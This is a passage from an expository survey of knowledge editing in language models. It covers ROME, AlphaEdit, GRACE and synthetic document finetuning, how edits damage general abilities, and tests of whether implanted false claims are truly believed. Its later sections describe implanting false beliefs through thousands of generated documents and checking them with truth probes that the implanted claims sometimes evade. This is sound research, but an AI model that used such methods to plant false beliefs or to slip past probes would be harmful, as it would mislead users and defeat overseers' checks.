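When a model writes out its reasoning, an edited fact has more chances to spread, but also more chances to conflict with what the model already knows. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CRANE*, using models that take images as well as text. Their main example, Vision-R1, writes its reasoning between special markers before answering. They had another language model read the reasoning, and counted an edit as successful only if the answer was right and the reasoning relied on the new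 fact. Scores on this measure and under teacher forcing differed by up to 99 percentage points.

The edits failed in three ways. In one, called structural collapse, the edit damages the model's ability to produce its usual reasoning format. After ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, a method that sends edited questions through a separate set of weights, none of Vision-R1's outputs had a valid format. With WISE, 68% were also repetitive or garbled. The new content could survive this damage to the mechanism, since the LoRA-edited model still passed the stricter test on 73.4% of questions that showed a new photograph of the subject.

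In cognitive dissonance, the model reasons about the new fact but rejects it. One test pairs a photograph of the central library of Mexico's national university, UNAM, with a statement that the building is Brasenose College, Oxford. Vision-R1 recognized the library and based its answer on that. When researchers supplied new facts in the prompt, its success rate was 57.2% if the image was compatible with the new fact and 10.8% if it wasn't.

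This may not be a failure. The model has good visual evidence against the statement and no reason to trust it, so a careful person in the same position might also reject it. A model that reasons well may therefore be less likely to accept edits, since they rarely come with evidence.

In shallow internalization, the model learns the answer to a question but not to the same question when it is reworded. GRACE stores edits in an external table and applies one when an input closely matches its entry. In Qwen2.5-VL, it succeeded on 91.2% of the original questions and 0.2% of the reworded ones. Fine-tuning and LoRA still worked on reworded questions, but they were among the methods that destroyed Vision-R1's reasoning format.

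Huang and colleagues then asked questions that required the edited fact as an intermediate step. When the image conflicted with the edit, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL used the new fact in 62.5% of cases. Models used it in at most 0.4% of cases with GRACE, with LiveEdit (another add-on method), or with the fact in the prompt.

Their own system, CRANE, keeps new facts in a searchable store. They trained its model to use retrieved facts that bear on the question, even when the image disagrees, and to ignore irrelevant ones. The model used the new fact in 96.9% of the conflicting cases, but only 40.8% of its final answers were right. So even a model that almost always carries an edited fact into its reasoning can fail at a later step, which somewhat supports the defence of editing methods.

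### Comparing an edited model with a Bayesian reasoner

All these benchmarks treat an edit's consequences as certain, though many are only probable. If an edit changes a model's answer about where someone went to university, the probabilities it gives to that person's possible occupations should change too, but it is hard to say by how much. In their 2024 paper on the problems of editing, Hase and colleagues built an artificial setting in which the correct change can be calculated exactly.

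The researchers generated 204 million tokens of text about 100,000 facts, based loosely on Wikidata. In the world the text describes, some properties depend on others. For example, where a person studied affects their likely occupation, and where they were born affects their likely citizenship. The text contains some noise, so a person's documents may name the wrong school. They trained a small transformer with 83 million parameters on this text, and it learned more than 90% of the facts.

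A Bayesian reasoner, which updates its probabilities by a fixed rule, provides the right answers. For a basic property such as a person's school, it counts how many sentences name each option *o* and adds one to every count:

$$p(o) = \frac{1 + c_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + c_{o'})}$$

Suppose the text links a person to one school 8 times, to a second school once, and to a third school never. The schools' probabilities are then 9/12, 2/12 and 1/12. An edit that assigns the person to the third school counts as additional sentences linking the person to that school. With 208 additional sentences, the third school's probability rises to 209/220, or 0.95. The researchers gave each edit either a weight of 1,000 sentences or the smallest weight that would raise the new answer's probability to 0.95.

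To find the person's occupation, the reasoner considers each school they might have attended:

$$p(\text{job}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school})$$

If 70% of people from the new school are politicians, compared with 10% from the other two (invented figures), the probability that this person is a politician becomes 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67.

Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with LoRA at rank one and compared it with the reasoner on 5,000 test cases. In one of them, the edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The reasoner's best guess about her occupation changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model's did not. These are the results for all the edits that should have changed such a dependent answer:

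| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with the reasoner on the edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Agrees with the reasoner on the dependent fact | 97% | 1% |
| Average error in probability, edited fact | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Average error in probability, dependent fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Inconsistency between a claim and "this claim is true" | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The fall from 97% to 1% shows that the edited fact had almost no useful effect on the facts that depended on it. The right answer changed in all these cases, so a model that kept its old answers would score close to zero. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the edit destroyed knowledge about occupations.

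The logical errors instead arose because the model had memorised sentences containing "not", "and" and "or" without learning what these words mean. It was already inconsistent before any edit, and its errors with these words hardly changed afterwards. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better.

The Bayesian reasoner's standard is also open to question, because it estimates a person's occupation only from where they studied and gives no special weight to sentences that state the occupation directly. Someone who had read many times that Coates was a producer could reasonably still believe it after learning that she had attended a different university. So part of the gap reflects the choice of this reasoner, and a model that kept the old occupation was not necessarily irrational.

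### Training a model on its own inferences

Ordinary training makes the statements in the training text more probable, but not necessarily their consequences. If models can draw consequences from a fact in the prompt but not from one in their weights, an editor could have the model work out the consequences first and then train it on them. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them.

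The method starts with one or more seed statements. The model writes statements that each seed implies and some that contradict it, then estimates the probability that each statement is true. The method then looks for the most probable consistent way to label all the statements true or false, and trains the model on those labelled true.

For example, suppose the model gives a seed statement a probability of 0.6, a statement the seed implies 0.2, and a statement that contradicts the seed 0.9 (invented figures). If the seed is true, the second statement must be true and the third false, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the seed is false, the most probable labelling makes the second false and the third true, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. This is higher, so the model labels the seed false, even though it gave the seed alone a probability of 0.6.

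This helped even without outside information. On CREAK, a test of claims about people and things, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters improved from 71.7% to 83.5% after training on its own statements. Without the consistency step it reached 77.5%, so checking the statements against each other accounted for about half the improvement.

To make an edit, the researchers treat the seed statement as true and discard any generated statement that conflicts with it. Starting from "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", the model might add that the UK is famous for country music, or that country music and the steam train come from the same country. The versions of the method that start from supplied statements improved accuracy by 3 to 26% on CREAK, MQuAKE and a test of whether models can state a learned fact in reverse.

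These gains support the learning view's claim that a new belief needs training on what surrounds it, a principle SDF applies with whole documents. But the method behind these gains teaches the consequences as further statements, so a better score doesn't show that the model now derives them from the edited fact. If a developer later edited the model to say that country music began in Ireland, it might still say that the UK is famous for country music, unless the developer generated new consequences and retrained the model on them.

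## Can a fact be changed without damaging general abilities?

Moving the Space Needle to Paris may take dozens of changes to the weights if an editor has to add each consequence of the new fact separately, and any harm these changes do to the rest of the network can add up. A model that has learned the tower's new location should still summarise a news story or solve a sum as well as before, just as the adding machine still adds after someone replaces the state that stands for 2. If the model gets worse at such tasks, the edits have altered the mechanism as well as the content.

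The usual neighbourhood test can miss this damage. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME on GPT-2 XL to change the maker of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft. The edited model passed the neighbourhood test but scored 54.6% on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, which is close to guessing. After another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, the model failed the neighbourhood test but scored 70.8% on PIQA.

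### Gradual decline, then collapse

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. They then tested the edited models on eight kinds of task unrelated to the edited facts, including mathematics, summarization and sentiment analysis. A single edit with the knowledge-neuron method reduced LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on all eight. ROME did less harm per edit, but scores tended to fall as edits accumulated. With MEND and MEMIT, which can insert many facts at once, larger batches of edits usually did more damage.

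Gu and colleagues attribute the losses to the size of the weight changes. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 10% of the numbers in the edited matrix had changed by more than 17.1% of their original value, and after 15 edits, 52.2% of them had. The total change was about seven times as large after 15 edits as after one, so the edits partly cancelled each other, but not nearly enough to keep the matrix close to its original state.

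Gu and colleagues then made each edit smaller by keeping the 40% of its elements that were largest relative to the original weights and setting the rest to zero. The edits retained more than 94% of their success on target prompts and paraphrases, and the models did better on most of the general tasks, though sentiment analysis remained a problem. So more than half of the elements in a typical edit contributed little to the new fact, and at least some of the damage was avoidable. Gu and colleagues don't know whether this still helps after many more edits.

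Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used ROME to insert up to 1,000 CounterFact facts, one at a time, into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They regularly tested the models on four language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. At first almost every new edit succeeded, but answers about neighbouring subjects got worse, the models lost some of the facts inserted earlier, and their task scores gradually fell. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single update made the model lose most of the earlier edits and all ability to do the tasks.

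Models edited with MEMIT lasted longer than those edited with ROME. GPT-J went through about 1,400 MEMIT edits before it suddenly collapsed, and it lost roughly a third as many inserted facts as it did with ROME. Its scores on the four tasks held up well, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before it collapsed.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the gradual phase to the way a transformer's layers depend on each other. Training adjusts the layers together, so the later ones can use what the earlier ones produce. Repeatedly editing only one layer makes its output less and less like what the later layers learned to use. In their experiments, the distance between the edited matrix and the original did grow steadily, then rose sharply at the point of collapse.

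### Why one edit could break a model

The sudden collapse had a different cause from the slow decline. Gupta and colleagues took the edit that had broken a model and applied it to a fresh copy, and the copy broke too. Such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

Yang and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when a model gives ordinary text a low probability, to find some of these edits in CounterFact for each of the three models they studied. GPT-2 XL's perplexity was about 68 after the Vanderbilt edit, which means it was about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 68 equally likely ones. After the Motion edit, its perplexity was 6,275. When they applied several methods to a sequence of these hard cases, nearly every combination of method and model led to collapse within a few dozen edits.

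In a follow-up, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues traced ROME's collapses largely to an inconsistency in its published code. ROME's formula divides by (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*, where *k* is the subject's key. The code used two versions of that key, one averaged over several pieces of preceding text and one from the subject's name alone. The two are usually similar, but if the name is a single token at the start of the prompt, the second is quite different and the denominator can be close to zero.

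In the earlier two-dimensional example, *C*⁻¹*k* was (1, 0.25) and the denominator was 1.25. If the code had used (1, −3.9) as the second version of the key, the denominator would have been 1 − 0.975 = 0.025, and the change to the matrix would have been 50 times as large. In GPT-2 XL, the average denominator was 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for those that caused a collapse.

Using the averaged key throughout reduced the highest perplexity among GPT-2 XL's collapse cases from 26,085 to 70.7, compared with 68.8 for the unedited model. However, only 5.2% of those edits worked on the target prompt, because the prompt still began with the bare name. Putting random text in front of the prompt raised this to 100%, but only 16.9% of paraphrases then gave the new answer.

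The most dramatic failures came mainly from a faulty calculation, so they are poor evidence that a fact can't be separated from the mechanisms around it. The slow decline is better evidence. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) also distinguishes some gradual decline, which researchers should expect as edits accumulate, from the collapse that a single disabling edit causes wherever it comes in the sequence.

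### How overlapping keys spread the damage

Even a correct ROME edit affects inputs that have nothing to do with its subject. If another input produces the key *q*, the edit changes the matrix's output for it by

$$(\hat{W} - W)q = (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1} q}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap, accounting for how often the model uses each direction. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 only for keys with no overlap. In the two-dimensional example, it was 0.8 for (1, 0) and 0.2 for (0, 1).

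Every token of every text passes through the edited matrix, so *q* could come from a line of code as easily as from a sentence about another landmark. Many edits can together do noticeable harm even if no single edit does. Suppose each edit has a correction of length 10 and an overlap of 0.01 with some key used in arithmetic (invented figures). One edit then shifts the output for that key by 0.1. After 100 edits, the shift would be about 1 if the corrections pointed in unrelated directions, and 10 if they all pointed the same way.

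This probably explains much of the gradual phase. It also suggests that it would help to stop edits from responding to the keys that matter for everything else.

### How far protection can go

AlphaEdit does this by removing from each change the part that responds to a protected set of keys. The protection has a cost when the new fact's key resembles the protected ones. Suppose the new key *k* is a combination of protected keys, so that *k* = *K*₀*a* for some list of numbers *a*. Then

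$$(W + \Delta P)k = (W + \Delta P)K_0 a = WK_0 a = Wk$$

and the output stays the same whatever change Δ the editor chooses.

In two dimensions, let *W* be the identity matrix again and let the editor protect the key (0, 1). The projection *P* then keeps the first coordinate of a key and sets the second to zero. If the new fact's key is (0, 2), *P* turns it into (0, 0), and no edit is possible.

A key of (0.1, 1) is not quite as bad, because a tenth of a unit gets through. To move its output to (3, 0), the editor needs

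$$\Delta P = \begin{bmatrix} 29 & 0 \\ -10 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The protected key still returns (0, 1), but the unprotected key (1, 0) now returns (30, −10) instead of (1, 0). The closer a new key is to the protected ones, the larger the change has to be, and it affects only the outputs of unprotected keys. AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes would prevent one this large, but the new key's output would then fall well short of its target.

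Protection therefore delays the damage by moving it to directions the model seldom uses. If the editor also protects each fact after adding it, fewer and fewer of those directions remain available for new edits.

### AlphaEdit over long sequences of edits

Independent researchers have found that AlphaEdit protects general abilities better than it protects other facts. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested edited models on mathematical reasoning. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.74 points after 10 ROME edits and was almost zero after 100. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, accuracy was nearly the same as before editing, and slightly higher on some tests.

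They also let the models write their own answers to questions about the edited facts, and had another language model judge them. These are percentages of correct answers after a sequence of edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | Target questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edits | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
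| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR, which looks facts up in an external store | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

The unedited model could answer only 15.5% of the unrelated questions, and after editing with AlphaEdit it could answer 8.0%, about half as many. SCR avoided that loss because it doesn't change the weights, but it makes the model slower to answer.

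Li and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with their own method, ALOE, over more than 800 edits, and the damage depended heavily on the model. AlphaEdit changed many of Llama 3.1's answers to unrelated questions, but all of Llama 2's stayed the same on two of the three datasets, as did 83.8% on CounterFact. After editing with ROME, neither Llama model could give even the new answers. Qwen3 gave about 98% of them, but no more than 20% of its unrelated answers stayed the same. Li and colleagues had an interest in showing AlphaEdit's weaknesses, and they didn't test general abilities.

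A model can lose facts and keep its reasoning, possibly because reasoning relies mostly on directions that the network uses all the time, which AlphaEdit protects, while many individual facts depend partly on rarer directions. If so, general abilities are easier to protect than the other facts that share a matrix with the edited one. But 100 edits is a short sequence for a method meant to keep a model up to date, and Ren and colleagues found that every weight-editing method they tested got worse at editing over longer sequences.

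### Is there a theoretical limit?

Ren and colleagues also offer a theory of why small weight changes could do disproportionate harm. Its main assumption concerns the hidden states at one layer. Across *n* texts, these states vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. The singular value *σ*ₖ measures the variation along direction *k*, so a typical hidden state has a component of size *σ*ₖ/√*n* in that direction. At layer 10 of Llama 3.1, the largest singular value was about 40 million times the smallest.

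Two other assumptions keep the mathematics simple: each edit is small enough for a linear approximation to hold, and the directions do not change from one edit to the next.

If an edit shifts a hidden state by *c*ₖ along direction *k*, the shift relative to the typical size is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

If *n* = 10,000 and the shift is 0.1 (invented figures), the typical size along a direction with a singular value of 500 is 5, so the shift is 2% of the typical size. Along a direction with a singular value of 0.5, the typical size is 0.005, so the same shift is 20 times the typical size. If successive edits push the same way, the relative shift grows in proportion to the number of edits.

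This result does not prove that editing must harm a model, because it follows almost directly from dividing by a small number and leaves open whether the model uses the directions in question. If later layers don't use a direction, a shift 20 times its usual size may be harmless. Ren and colleagues say they don't assume these directions are meaningful, and they describe their account as a falsifiable hypothesis. They call their main assumption "dimensional collapse", a rather strong term for the middle layers of Llama 3.1, where the hidden states effectively use more than three-quarters of the available dimensions.

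To connect the theory with behaviour, they compared the typical size of the relative shifts with how well the edits worked. For ROME, larger shifts went with lower scores on all four measures in the table, with correlations between −0.86 and −0.91. The same was true of MEMIT on three of the four measures, while AlphaEdit had no significant correlations. Shifts and failures both increase as edits accumulate, so the correlations don't establish that the shifts caused the failures.

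The third assumption also fails in practice, because the rarely used directions drifted quickly during a sequence of edits. Ren and colleagues argue that this drift makes the damage worse than the theory predicts. It also means that the formula no longer describes long sequences, where the damage is greatest. They conclude that degradation is "largely independent of the specific editing algorithm", but that is hard to reconcile with AlphaEdit, which left the model's reasoning ability almost unchanged. The evidence supports the narrower claim that most current methods damage a model when used repeatedly.

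### What training on documents changes

The theorem applies however a researcher obtained the weight change, so it covers training too. Yet synthetic document finetuning seems to leave general skills intact. Sutradhar and Roger tested their models on MMLU and GPQA, which are multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and on GSM8K, which is school mathematics problems. Training made no difference beyond the noise in the scores. But AdaLoRA failed completely on sequences of single facts, so training is not always safe. Synthetic document finetuning may do better because its documents are varied, or because researchers train on them in one run.

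Ordinary benchmarks may not be the right place to look for the damage, however. Thousands of confident documents about something false could affect how a model judges other claims. Nutter and colleagues therefore devised a test of whether a model can tell real things from fictional ones, and Sutradhar and Roger adopted it. They ask whether some entity *e* is real or fictional, begin the model's answer with "It is", and read off the probabilities of the next word:

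$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

If the model gives "real" a probability of 0.03 and "fictional" 0.01, then *p*(*e*) is 0.75. The researchers average *p*(*e*) over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. Reality separation is the average *p*(*e*) for 24 real entities minus the average for 24 fictional ones of the same types. It is 1 for a model that always tells them apart and 0 for one that can't. Taking the difference cancels any general preference for the word "real".

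The researchers took one set of fictional entities from well-known stories and paired each with a real one, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. For the other set, they used made-up names that could not have been in the model's training data, such as the mineral "orrenite", which they paired with olivine.

| Fictional entities | Model | Real things judged real | Fictional things judged real | Separation |
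| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From known stories | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| From known stories | SDF on one claim | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| From known stories | Trained to accept tagged claims | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |
| Made up for the test | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Made up for the test | SDF on one claim | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Made up for the test | Trained to accept tagged claims | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

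The figures for SDF on one claim are averages over 25 models, each of which learned a different false claim from 10,000 documents. These models still recognised real things and mostly still classed Hogwarts as fictional, but they tended to accept unfamiliar names much more often than before.

The model trained to accept tagged claims had learned from documents about far more false claims than the single-claim models had, yet its judgement suffered less. The tag, which the single-claim models lacked, may have led it to treat those claims as special. In Nutter and colleagues' experiments, grafting also damaged judgement less than ordinary SDF did. So the amount of damage depends on how researchers teach a claim.

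The test uses only 24 pairs of each type and looks at the model's first word, with reasoning turned off. A model that favours "real" as its first word might still reach the right answer if it were allowed to reason first.

### Broken machinery or an unwanted lesson?

When a model can no longer detect paraphrases after hundreds of ROME edits, it's probably because the edits disturbed weights that the skill also used, as the pattern view would predict, and not because the model learned something false about paraphrases. But removing more than half of each edit, or keeping it away from heavily used directions, reduced the damage and left much of the new content in place. This is evidence against the stronger claim that a fact can't be changed separately from the general machinery at all.

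The loss of reality separation looks more like something the model learned. Ten thousand documents that describe a false claim as ordinary fact may also teach it that unfamiliar things in confident text usually exist. If so, the underlying mechanism still works, and the training taught the model more than the researchers intended. Some spread of this kind would follow from the learning view, which holds that a model adopts new beliefs by changing connected ones.

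The comparison is uneven because the SDF models had each learned one claim, whereas the gradual decline from weight edits built up over many edits. Sutradhar and Roger didn't run the reality test on models edited with ROME or AlphaEdit. Using those methods to insert the same false claims and then running the test would help separate the two explanations. If these edits also made models more willing to believe in orrenite, the false content itself would be a likely cause. If only SDF had that effect, the documents would be the more likely cause.

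## Does an edited model believe the new fact or only state it?

Dennett's Tom can state that he has a brother in Cleveland, but he can't name the brother and insists that he is an only child. Similarly, an edited model may complete the Space Needle prompt with "Paris", and even give France as the country, yet ignore the new location when it plans a trip and drop the claim as soon as a user objects.

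In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues tried to measure belief depth, or how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. A deep belief affects tasks that involve it only indirectly, it withstands scrutiny and argument, and the network represents it the way it represents ordinary true statements. A claim can pass only the tests of behaviour, which are roughly what a dispositionalist would ask for, or only the tests of representation, which address the representationalist's question about what is inside the model.

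### Twenty-four false claims

The researchers wrote 24 false claims and sorted them into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | Relation to what the model already knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing contradicts it |
| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts particular reports |
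| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

The researchers usually implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, and they compared three methods. The first was a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. The second method was AlphaEdit, and the third was SDF, which uses thousands of generated documents.

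The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it accepts only single links between a subject and an object. Each claim came with a description several paragraphs long, which the researchers had to break into one-sentence edits. One claim was that Kansas voters narrowly passed an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022. If an edit left out the state and the year, the model couldn't connect it with the other edits about the vote. If the edit included them, the hidden state that AlphaEdit used as its key also reflected all the surrounding words. Adding more rewordings of each edit didn't consistently help. AlphaEdit's poor results therefore partly reflect this mismatch, and they are weaker evidence about editing a simple fact like the Space Needle's location.

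### Using the claim without being asked about it

The first tests asked about the claim only indirectly. In the downstream tasks, the model did a job, such as writing code, for which the claim mattered. Questions about causal implications covered things that would be different if the claim were true, such as the safety rules in a commercial bakery. Fermi estimates required a rough calculation of an unknown quantity. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

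One claim, attributed to several invented studies, was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices in proportions related to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should require psychology or more quantitative courses, the SDF model and the prompted model recommended psychology and cited the invented studies. The AlphaEdit model discussed both options without mentioning the claim.

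Another question asked for the annual tuition revenue from degrees combining psychology and finance in the northeastern United States. The SDF model estimated about $66 million, the prompted model $23 million and the AlphaEdit model $23.4 million. The prompted model attributed some of the demand to the false theory, while the AlphaEdit model reached almost the same total without it. So the judge couldn't tell from the total alone whether a model had used the theory, and had to consider its reasoning.

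Prompting and SDF generally did well on these tests, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. Some effects were remote. For example, the false law of gravity changed estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. SDF claims also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

A model can learn to state a claim without learning to use it in indirect tests. Slocum and colleagues found, for instance, that training on diverse documents worked much better than training on paraphrases in indirect tests, but made little difference on direct questions.

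For events after the training data ended, a high score is weak evidence that a method worked, because the unedited model often agreed with the false versions already. The researchers had picked surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and written false versions in which these events hadn't happened.

A model may also mention a claim because training has made the topic prominent, rather than because it has inferred that the claim is relevant. Even with the tag and the ordinary web pages, SDF models brought up their claim slightly more often than the original model when answering distantly related questions. In the finance example, the SDF model might have inferred that the theory was relevant, or it might have mentioned the theory only because training had made the topic prominent.

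### Challenging the model

Prominence is less likely to explain how models respond when someone disputes the claim. In one test, the system prompt included a warning that the model's recent training had contained something false and an instruction to answer from common sense and first principles. This reduced belief only slightly in the SDF models but substantially in the prompted ones. In reality, 59% of Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment, but the SDF model still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted and AlphaEdit models both answered that it had failed.

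In another test, the model read a passage stating its implanted claim and had to say what was wrong with it. The SDF model raised a confused point about whether the courts were still blocking an abortion ban, but kept the false result. Other models had to defend their claim over four turns against a second language model that looked for contradictions. SDF models generally maintained their claims, except for some of the egregious ones, and often tried to persuade the other model, while prompted models often conceded.

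Training worked less well for the gravity claim. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar when they showed a model the true and false laws side by side. Perhaps the model never believed the claim and only learned to use it in physics problems. Or it may hold both laws and use one or the other depending on the form of the question. A dispositionalist could say that it partly believes the inverse cube law, since it has only some of the dispositions that go with the belief. A researcher who had used only one of these tests would have reported a clear success or a clear failure, depending on the test.

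Reasoning for longer made little difference to whether an edited model kept to an implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and used four methods to make it reason for longer. In one response it noted that people commonly advise baking cakes at 350°F, but still settled on the implanted 450°F. It switched between the implanted claim and the truth in no more than about 10% of its reasoning. When it did switch, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and away from it on plausible ones. The tests stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model then began to repeat itself, so they don't show what a model that reasons productively for much longer would do. The researchers suspect that current training gives models little reason to question their own beliefs.

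New evidence had a much larger effect than argument or reflection. When a simulated web search returned the true account, belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. In the control, the unedited model gave up its genuine knowledge about as readily when the search returned the false account. Giving way to an authoritative source therefore doesn't show that an implanted belief is shallower than an ordinary one.

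### Pretending to believe

A model could pass many of these tests by pretending to believe the claim. To check this, the researchers told the unedited model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. They then put models in situations where the false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model was much less likely than the SDF models to stick to subtle falsehoods and false versions of earlier events. So SDF had a different effect from an instruction to pretend.

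The researchers also put a notice at the top of each training document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Some notices also listed the false parts. When asked, models easily recognized that these documents were untrustworthy. Yet training on them still implanted the plausible claims about as well as without the notice, and only belief in the egregious claims weakened. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more credible ones made no difference. Training on conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend the claim was true did prevent belief. The model stopped asserting the claim once the researchers removed those instructions.

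These results weaken the idea that SDF works by giving the model evidence, since a sensible reader would discount a report labelled false at the start. The model's existing beliefs do seem to matter, because the probability that the unedited model gave to a false answer predicted fairly well how firmly SDF would implant it (*r*² was near 0.6 on most tests). But the model apparently doesn't judge the source. If Dennett is right that a belief is something the believer has endorsed, SDF may produce something that behaves like a belief but isn't one. Flew thought that how someone acquired a disposition was irrelevant, so on his view it would still be a belief.

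### Two kinds of truth probe

Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on 200 general-knowledge questions, using hidden states from layer 35 of the edited 70-billion-parameter model. They then tested the probes on the false and true versions of each implanted claim. A claim passed only if the probe labelled the false version true and the true version false.

Claims implanted by prompting and by SDF mostly passed the truth probes, apart from the egregious ones. But the prompted models often dropped their claims under pressure, so an ordinary truth probe apparently can't tell a claim that a model holds firmly from one that it is only going along with. Sutradhar and Roger, however, used the Jacobian lens and found words such as "false" in a model's hidden states after it had read a false claim in its prompt. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different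 models and prompts, and a hidden state could fall on the "true" side of a probe while also containing a sign of falsehood.

The second kind of probe was adversarial. Unlike an ordinary probe, it was trained on some of the implanted claims, labelled with their real truth values, to find any direction that separates falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues reasoned that if even this probe classified an implanted falsehood as true, the model probably believes it.

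A simplified two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose ordinary true statements have the hidden state (1, 0), ordinary false ones (−1, 0), and implanted falsehoods (1, 1), where the second number is a trace of the implanting. An ordinary probe with the direction (1, 0) scores implanted falsehoods at 1, the same as ordinary truths. An adversarial probe could learn the direction (1, −2), which scores ordinary truths at 1 and both kinds of falsehood at −1.

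But that probe might have learned only to recognize recent training. True claims implanted by the same method might also have the hidden state (1, 1), and the probe would then wrongly classify them as false. To test this, the researchers implanted 20 true claims and 20 false ones in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. To succeed, a probe had to classify the implanted true claims as true and the implanted false ones as false.

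The adversarial probes still identified most of the false claims. With SDF, they missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The misses on later events are weak evidence, because the model had never learned what really happened and so had no knowledge that contradicted the claims. The three misses on earlier events are stronger evidence, but they are few. When the researchers left out the implanted truths, the probes caught more of the claims about earlier events, which suggests that SDF leaves some trace. A linear probe can also miss a difference that a more complex one would detect.

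The claims that the probes caught are also hard to interpret. Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe can pick out a claim even if the model believes it. When they broke one adversarial probe down into simpler features, they found that it used features for truth and falsehood, but also some that respond to hypothetical scenarios and others that respond to how normal something seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have relied on this difference. But people can believe a fact they find strange, such as that a day on Venus lasts longer than its year. The features for hypothetical scenarios are more worrying, since they might mean that the model represents the claim as a supposition, the possibility that concerned Chalmers.

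The adversarial results also come from a much smaller model than most of the behavioural results, and that model had 40 implanted claims instead of one. They therefore don't show whether the 70-billion-parameter model that defended the Kansas result also represented it as false.

### Writing one answer and choosing another

A much simpler test can expose some edits that only change what a model says. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave edited models a multiple-choice question with the old and new answers as options, sometimes adding "uncertain" as a third. If a model writes the new answer to an open question but doesn't choose it here, they call this surface compliance. In their example, a model was edited to teach it that Superman belongs to the DC Universe. It writes "DC Universe" when asked the open question, but chooses its original wrong answer,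 "New Gods", on the multiple-choice question.

They applied 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit and with two newer methods for long sequences of edits, RLEdit and UltraEdit:

| Method | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit made the model write the new answer far more often but had little effect on which answer it chose in the multiple-choice test. These figures come from one of the paper's tables, where both methods score slightly above the unedited model on that test, but according to the paper's text they score below it. Both also made the model choose "uncertain" more often when that was an option.

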